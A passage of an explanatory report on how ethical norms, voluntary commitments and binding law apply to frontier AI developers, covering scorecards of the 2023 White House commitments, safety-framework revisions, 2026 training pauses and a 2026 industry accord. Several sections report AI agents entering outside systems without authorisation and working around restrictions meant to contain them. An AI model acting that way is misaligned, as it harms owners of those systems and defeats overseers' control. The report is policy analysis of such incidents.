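# Binding law for frontier AI developers and its relation to ethical norms

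## Ethical norms, voluntary commitments and binding law

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is a large computer program that learns its abilities from data instead of following hand-written rules. Frontier developers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute for Security and Technology put their number at roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Laws define the group differently, usually by the computing power or money used to train a model or by the company's revenue, so one law may cover a company that another leaves out.

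An ethical norm is a standard of right conduct that binds people through conscience or social expectation, whether or not a court can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. Binding law is a rule that a public authority makes and can enforce by penalty, order or lawsuit. The same requirement can take all three forms. "A developer should be able to switch off its own system" is an ethical norm when an engineer believes it, a voluntary commitment when her company announces it, and binding law when a legislature enacts it with a fine for noncompliance.

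### Why outsiders have a stake

Customers who dislike how a company builds its models can stop paying, but most of the people a serious failure would hurt have no such option because they never dealt with the developer. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Legislators have tried to define the scale of the worst cases. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*The Frontier Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has the full definition). The definition includes harm to people who do not use the model. Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since revised it.

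People affected by frontier AI may also live in a different country from its developers. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, argued in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing any. These countries may still bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and disruption of work. Their voters have no say over the legislatures that could regulate the developers.

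In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that AI agents, models that can act on a computer or the internet by themselves, had entered outside systems without authorisation during research or security tests (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are going rogue*). OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions meant to contain them, and the company, which also reviewed agents in training, notified more than 100 organisations. The other three companies traced their cases to faulty test environments with a live internet connection. Anthropic disclosed its fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Critics of the industry blame lax security at the companies for many of these events, while others fear that agents could come to pursue an agenda of their own. Both views recur in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*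 (2026).

### Degrees of bindingness

A norm can bind a company to at least seven degrees. The weakest is a statement the company can withdraw at any time, and the strongest is a licence it must have before it can act at all.

| Degree | Who writes the norm | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of values | The company | Staff and journalists, if they choose; nobody has a right to | Criticism, perhaps resignations |
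| Public promise | The company, often after talks with a government | Researchers, the press, the government that received the promise | Loss of trust and goodwill |
| Promise under consumer-protection law | The company | A consumer-protection agency or attorney general | An order to stop misleading people; penalties for defying the order |
| Code of practice tied to a legal duty | Experts and officials, with companies at the table; a legislature writes the duty behind it | The regulator | The company must prove compliance another way or face penalties under the duty itself |
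| Disclosure statute | A legislature writes the duty to publish; the company writes most of what it publishes | An agency or attorney general, and anyone who reads the documents | Penalties for silence or false statements |
| Standards statute | A legislature, or an agency acting for it | An agency, or inspectors it approves | Penalties, and orders to repair or stop |
| Licence | An agency, under a statute | The agency, before the activity begins | Refusal, suspension or loss of permission |

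Google's AI principles are an example of the weakest kind of commitment, which a company can change without anyone's permission. In 2018, Google listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025, it rewrote the principles and removed the list.

A public promise is firmer because it names something an outsider can later look for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, counted 20 signatories in *Toward a Federal Framework*. How firm a promise is also depends on its verb. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six technology companies "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, as quoted in CNA's *US administration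 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that tries to meet that deadline and fails has not clearly broken its commitment.

Some promises gain legal force without a new statute. US law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, can treat a false public assurance as deception. In the best-known case, the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. The law on deception has two limits. It does not require companies to promise anything, so a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less. Deception also depends on whether a statement misled consumers, so the law fits poorly when an AI agent enters the server of a stranger who never read the statement.

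A code of practice is a detailed document that a company may sign to show how it meets a broader legal duty. The European Union has one for makers of general-purpose AI models, which includes a chapter on safety and security. The EU AI Act imposes the duty itself, so a developer that declines to sign the code must still find another way to show the regulator that it complies.

Disclosure laws require frontier AI developers to describe their precautions but specify much less about how good those precautions must be. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws for these developers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that closely tracks the state laws. By the day it deploys a new model, a developer would have to publish a report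 on the model's intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and mitigation steps, and on the part third parties played. It would also have to review its safety framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. In July 2025, California's legislators added to their bill a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, but they later removed it. CSIS found that the final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one, whereas the Illinois law makes the audit compulsory and to that extent sets a standard.

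Under a standards statute, a public authority decides what counts as safe enough. No American statute yet does this in full for frontier models. The nearest example is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would require models to meet government-set safety standards and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. They contrast it with the revised FRONTIER Act, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

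Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, whereas a standards statute lets a developer proceed unless an official intervenes. Under licensing, the burden of delay therefore falls on the developer rather than the regulator. A licence can cover the product or the firm. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves, on the pattern of national banks, with reapproval every ten years; her plan is a framework and not yet a bill, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

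Some proposals resemble a licence but work differently. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute commented that such a requirement binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, a concern that applies to every degree in the lower half of the table. A statute may restrain a company less than a promise its customers watch closely if the agency responsible is too small to apply it.

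Governments can also act on frontier developers through powers that don't come from AI statutes. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing regime as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the debate over licensing is partly about whether to put a power that officials already use into law, with procedures and limits.

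The degrees matter because the content of the norms varies so little. CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine share the same core duties for developers, which are to adopt a safety framework, assess their model's risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. The duties in the voluntary Seoul commitments are hard to tell apart from those in the California statute. Most of the difference is in the last two columns of the table.

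### Whether a norm is right, whether companies follow it, and whether it should be law

Whether developers ought to be able to shut a system down is a separate question from whether the law should require it, though people who argue about AI regulation often treat the two as one. California's legislature passed a bill, S.B. 1047, that included a full-shutdown requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left the requirement out. Then in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the capability by federal law. Some legislators' views on whether to compel it changed in those two years, though the ethical case for being able to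 stop a dangerous machine probably changed little.

The same bill shows how a legal rule can differ from the norm behind it. Its text covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A developer could therefore comply with the bill as worded and still repeat the conduct that led its sponsors to write it.

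Whether companies follow a norm settles less about the need for a law than speakers on either side assume. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's remark in December that the actions of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, demonstrated both that he "cannot be trusted" and that Congress had an obligation to pass laws. She may be right on both counts, but inferring the second from the first also requires assuming that a law would change the conduct, that officials could detect violations, and that the law would not do more damage than it prevents. Good behaviour does not show that legislation is unnecessary either, since a company that keeps its word now can withdraw it later.

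Moving from "this is right" to "this should be law" needs the same care. Ohemeng-Boamah argued that because human dignity is at stake in AI, companies cannot be left to decide such matters. Many people share both views, but plenty of sound norms, such as gratitude or candour between friends, would make bad laws. People can also oppose a law while respecting the norm behind it. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected "overly burdensome regulation" while pairing AI innovation with security. CSIS interpreted the companies' preference for light rules as a wish for flexibility, not necessarily a wish to minimise safety measures. That interpretation is charitable, and it can be tested only against what the companies have done.

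### The order of the work

People who want to turn an ethical norm into a binding rule, or to judge a rule said to be based on one, do best to start by comparing what companies voluntarily promised with what they did. They can then decide whether any gap calls for law. A law needs a stated purpose, and religious and moral traditions have long experience with that question. Catholic teaching, which Pope Leo XIV applied to AI in an encyclical of May 2026, uses two ideas in particular. The common good is the social conditions that let people, as groups and as individuals, reach their fulfilment, and it is more than the sum of private interests. Subsidiarity is the principle that higher bodies should support lower ones and not take over what the lower ones can do themselves. Other traditions approach questions of law and enforcement differently.

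Once the purpose is clear, the drafter must decide whom the law covers and what it requires of them. The drafter must then provide for verification, much of it by independent audit, in which an outside party checks whether a company does what its own policy or the law requires. The law must also establish who can stop a dangerous release and who pays if harm still occurs. Finally, the drafter must set penalties and decide which level of government imposes them. In the United States, that decision depends on whether federal law preempts, or displaces, state law, on which Congress has not agreed.

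## Checking what voluntary commitments have delivered

Testing a voluntary commitment means asking whether the company's promise was specific enough for an outsider to tell if it was kept, whether there is public evidence that the company kept it, and whether the company continued to do so once it was against its commercial interests.

How easily a commitment can be checked depends on its wording. In 2023 a group of AI companies committed to "protecting children", which is hard to check because nearly every large technology company has done some things for children and left others undone. In December 2026 a smaller group agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which is easy to check because it specifies an act and a deadline. A practical way to begin is to copy out the promise, break it into separate acts, and write down which document would prove each act before looking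 for any documents. If no document could prove an act, the search will not show whether the company did it.

A company has no reason to break a promise that doesn't conflict with its interests, so it takes longer to test whether it will keep one that does. All the companies in the 2023 group published what their models could do, which also helps sell them. An outsider can learn more from how a company acts when a safeguard would delay a release or let a rival get ahead.

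### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

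Many who welcomed the announcement treated it as a beginning. In reactions collected by Common Dreams (2023), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, called it a "modest, but necessary, step" and was glad to see companies agree on the norms. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both wanted enforceable rules to come next.

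The most thorough check came two years later, when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

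| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% (see below) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities and safety | 7 | 64% |
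| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges, and educating the public | 3 | 35% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

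The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Membership of an industry association may also explain the gap. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, about the same as the weaker companies in the September group. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of signing early from the effects of joining the association or being a large AI developer.

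Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for securing them, which is the figure other writers tend to repeat, but its results section gives 22.9%. The averages differ because the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points on this commitment, while the charts give it all three. Without those points, the September group's average would be about 43%. Securing weights is the weakest of the eight commitments by either figure.

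### What a score based on public evidence can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that at least one company had earned each of the three points on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

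A point is also weak evidence, because it rests on the company's own documents and nobody inspected the practice they describe. The score for marking AI-generated content was 92% largely because companies that make no audio or image models received the points despite having nothing to mark. By simple arithmetic, those four indicators add 13 percentage points to such a company's total. Among the eight companies that do make these models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where the same company's other conduct worked against the goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

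The vagueness of the promises also affected the scoring. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, about a quarter. The scope of the commitments also changed between signings. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Read literally, the July version required nothing of a signatory that never surpassed the leading models of the day.

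Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, though the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page does not prove that the actions were adequate, but critics can use it to find what to check.

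The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. A developer that already attacked its own models before release could promise to do so without changing its behavior. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months on what they did for each one, partly to reveal such cases. The scores also cover only the period up to the end of 2024, before the events that tested these companies hardest.

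### The Seoul commitments and changes to safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had 16 signatories at first. CSIS's count of 20 includes companies that joined later. The group was more international than the signatories of the White House commitments, with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. It also included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments.

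The safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Signatories would use them to set the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is more specific than most of the 2023 text. An outsider can check whether a framework exists and contains thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments don't prevent it from changing them.

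Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known test of whether such a framework holds up under pressure. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

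Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer does not stop the others. If the more careful companies pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. This is a serious argument, and people can make it in good faith. A pause that only changes which company builds a dangerous model first may protect nobody. Still, the original pledge mattered most in a close race, which is the situation Anthropic has now excepted. A company gives up much more by pausing in a close race than when it has a comfortable lead, and people had valued the pledge because it seemed to cover close races too.

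In fairness, Anthropic made the change openly. A company that has concluded it would not keep a promise does less harm by withdrawing the promise than by leaving it on its website. Anthropic was also not the first to make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change.

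ARI, a Washington group that advocates regulation, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. ARI doesn't name the three or give examples there, so the statement is best read as a summary of its case. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI fit it, as does Google's 2025 rewrite of its AI principles, although those are separate from its safety framework.

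### The pauses of 2026

The same companies stopped some of their own work later in 2026, though no statute required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

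OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions, the company stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

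These decisions are evidence that AI companies sometimes stop without a law, even though idle training capacity is expensive and withholding a finished model gives rivals time to catch up. The pauses also show that a company's conduct can be only loosely connected to its written pledges. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it still paused part of its training that summer, on a much smaller scale than the old pledge envisaged.

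The pauses are limited evidence for voluntary restraint. Most followed an intrusion or an escape, so they limited further damage but did not prevent the initial damage. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The administration had just imposed its June export controls on Anthropic's models and, as ARI notes, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, so executives could reasonably expect more intervention if they did not act themselves. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had access to the model.

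### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord's name reflects an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had scored fairly well on those commitments, are not parties to the accord.

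The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. It describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
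- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

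Banks and listed companies have long worked in much this way, as the National Law Review pointed out. The principle is that managers should not be the only ones to judge whether their own controls work. But the accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. Taken literally, his phrase makes the accord only an ethical norm. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation for its major developers. That was a change from June, when, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government itself would examine frontier models before release.

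The September text had no deadlines, but officials and companies added some on 3 December, when they met to discuss how to carry it out. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up their internal teams and to hire "an external auditor", who will monitor the safety of their models. They are also to announce a process for putting their internal controls in place by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then.

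The deadlines make the accord easier to test than anything the companies signed in 2023. In early January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. It will be harder to judge whether the appointment means much, because the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which tests to run or what access to expect. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. The September wording called for an "independent" external auditor to assess whether the company's controls worked. The December wording omits "independent" and refers to monitoring model safety. This may just be loose drafting, but a company looking for the easiest way to comply could take advantage of it.

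The companies have no duty to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS noted, so outsiders may have only a company's word that it passed. This repeats the main design fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, a year after they published advice on how to fix it.

It is also unclear what a company must do when safety becomes expensive. Suppose an auditor finds, a month before a planned release, that a developer's controls do not reliably stop its agents from entering outside systems. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord does not require the company to delay the release, tell the government or warn anyone whose systems might be at risk.

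### Defenders and critics of the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in what each company is building. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also favored the accord, arguing that detailed technical rules tend to lock in practices that soon go out of date, whereas companies can revise their controls as their models change. It added that an auditor may catch a flaw in a company's process before anyone is harmed, and that audit records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also saw an advantage in companies choosing their own auditors, because the government then does not have to license them. It thought courts might come to treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but expected this to take a while.

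The critics doubt that companies will police themselves well when their profits are at stake. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in an interview that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). ARI objects that people who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still a good one, and the accord does not answer it.

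The accord's supporters also have doubts. Cato asked what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign, and it noted that smaller companies had no say in rules that might one day govern them. It was more troubled that the accord does not limit the government. The accord lists the companies' duties but not the actions officials may take after a breach, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an export control of the kind used against Anthropic's models in June. A company could satisfy its auditor and still not know whether the government might act against it. Khan and Cato would disagree about most regulation, but both have found that the accord leaves out what a statute would normally contain.

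### Punishing a broken promise as deception

Cato's claim that the accord is enforceable to some extent rests mainly on the FTC's power to act against deceptive public promises. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

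If one of the six companies has hired no auditor by 31 December but still advertises its adherence to the accord, a case against it looks plausible. The representation would be the document its chief executive or president signed, which declares that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A reasonable customer would assume that an auditor was at work. The company might argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its auditor, but the FTC has traditionally presumed that express claims are material, and business customers may well care.

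Suppose the company hires a firm with little experience, gives it two weeks and limited access, and announces that it has met the deadline. Almost everything in the announcement would be true, so the FTC would have to show that "independent external auditor" led customers to expect more than they got. The accord sets no standard that would help the agency show this. The board reviews would be even harder to enforce, because the companies only "aim" to hold them.

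The agency must also want to bring the case. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on how the law of deception applies to AI companies, so it clearly sees policing their public claims as part of its job. But the statement was concerned with developers secretly distorting a model's answers to factual questions, which has little to do with safety audits, and a proposed statement creates no new legal duties. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that under the Trump administration the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them. The administration has also told it to review earlier investigations and orders and, where appropriate, to seek changes to orders that unduly burden AI innovation. A false claim to have hired an auditor would be the kind of claim the agency still pursues.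 But the administration sets the agency's priorities and would like companies to police themselves, so it may not be eager to show that its own accord has failed.

Even a determined FTC would have trouble holding a company to a promise it has publicly withdrawn. Deception law covers a developer that keeps a promise on its website while secretly ignoring it. But a developer that announces in advance that it will no longer do what it promised, as Anthropic did when it revised its pledge to pause, has probably not misled anyone about the future. Customers who had relied on the old wording might have a complaint about the past, but the FTC could hardly use it to make the company pause. Any of the six signatories could leave the accord in the same way, by public announcement.

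## Deciding whether a commitment needs the force of law

Companies that can leave an agreement simply by announcing their departure have the most reason to leave when a safeguard makes them lose business. The usual argument for binding law starts from this problem, and a small game with invented numbers illustrates the argument.

### What competition does to a costly promise

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a safeguard that slows their releases. Each can keep it or drop it, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

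| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
| A drops it | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep a safeguard. If B keeps its safeguard, A gets a payoff of 8 by keeping its own and 10 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both drop their safeguards and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford applies it to AI developers, arguing that those who ignore safety move faster and spend less, which pushes the others to do the same.

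A law with an expected penalty of 3 for dropping the safeguard changes these payoffs. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 10 with a 30% chance of enforcement would be enough. A developer that drops its safeguard while its rival keeps theirs now gets 7, less than the 8 it gets by keeping it. If its rival has dropped the safeguard, the developer gets 2 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. Keeping the safeguard is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore keep it, get 8 and pay no penalty, so a company can sincerely ask for a law that would penalize it for dropping the safeguard while refusing to keep the safeguard alone.

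An expected penalty above 2 is enough to make both developers keep the safeguard, because dropping it gains a developer 2 if its rival keeps it and 1 if its rival doesn't. If the expected penalty is below 1, both developers still drop the safeguard and are occasionally penalized. Between 1 and 2, each developer wants to keep the safeguard only if the other drops it, so one is likely to bear the burden alone.

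These results depend on several assumptions. If customers avoided careless developers, so that a company that dropped its safeguard alone got 7 instead of 10, neither company would want to drop first, and a credible exchange of promises might be enough. If the two companies play the game repeatedly, and each threatens to drop its safeguard for good once the other does, both will keep it provided they value the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard from outside a laboratory, and a company that expects the next model to decide the race will not care much about later rounds. The law must also penalise developers who drop the safeguard more than those who keep it, because an equal penalty would not change anyone's choice.

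The game only partly matches what developers have done. Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its pledge to pause were close to A's reasoning, but the pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes accept the burden of stopping without a statute. The game is most useful for judging whether a particular promise is burdensome enough to keep, and compliance hard enough to observe, for competition to undermine it.

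### People outside the company and owners who come later

The table leaves out everyone except the two companies. If both got 9 from dropping the safeguard, they would have no dilemma and no reason to want a law, but the people exposed to their models would be in just as much danger.

A company's managers answer to its owners and, less directly, to its customers, but if its AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may be neither. An industry's concern for its reputation only partly protects such outsiders. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that chemical companies organised to protect their shared reputation, and that a trade association can do this by changing how the public sees the industry, without dealing with the pollution. Public law gives outsiders a vote on the rule, an agency to complain to and sometimes a right to sue.

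This argument from accountability applies even if the company has done nothing wrong. People who bear a serious risk have a claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable, and even a generous company policy doesn't give them one. The argument is weaker across borders, because an American statute gives a voter in Ghana no more say than an American company's policy does.

Managers and owners also change. In November 2026 an editorial in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion. In its prospectus, the company acknowledged risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems escaping human control. The new shareholders have been warned of these risks but have not personally promised to reduce them.

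The pressure behind a promise can fade, as it did with Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons. Wildeford traces the pledge to employee protests in 2018 over Project Maven, a contract with the US military. By 2021 Google had taken on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and employees who protested lost their jobs. Google cited competition and geopolitics when it removed the pledge in 2025. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but Google did not need to persuade anyone outside the company. A legislature, by contrast, has to vote in public to repeal a statute. A new administration can still stop enforcing one, but the people affected have more chance to object than when a company drops a pledge.

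### Whether lawmakers can write a good rule

Developers know far more than legislators about how their models work and which safeguards help. Wildeford warns that well-meant rules can backfire, citing the US National Environmental Policy Act. Full reviews under that law sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean-energy projects. He would rather see companies show that a practice works before a legislature requires it. Aviation developed this way. Airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal rules.

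Lawmakers' limited technical knowledge is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to do their work, but a weaker one against giving them any legal duties. A legislature that could not design a test for dangerous capabilities can still require developers to run one, explain how they did it and answer an official's questions. Lawmakers also lack knowledge partly because the companies hold most of the evidence and can decline to share it. But an agency will learn little from the companies' answers unless it has someone who can judge them.

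Rules also become outdated. An inspector may learn almost nothing about an agent that can operate a computer from a test written for a chatbot. Legislators can set a date for reviewing the law, or leave the technical detail to standards that an agency updates. A company can revise its own policy in a week, which lets it replace an obsolete safeguard quickly but also lets it drop one just because it is expensive. Waiting for practices to mature is also risky because, as Wildeford notes, aviation had decades to develop its standards and AI may not.

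Another worry is that large companies will shape the law or profit from it. A requirement that costs $5 million a year is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but may be fatal for a start-up, so an established developer can gain from a strict rule. Officials who deal with the same few companies every week may also come to adopt the companies' views, which economists call regulatory capture. Exempting small firms reduces the cost problem, and publishing drafts and lobbying contacts makes influence easier to spot. Large companies have at least as much influence over voluntary commitments, which they help to write with fewer outsiders involved. Still, a law that favours them does more damage than a self-serving promise, because it also binds their competitors and is harder to undo.

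### Rivals abroad

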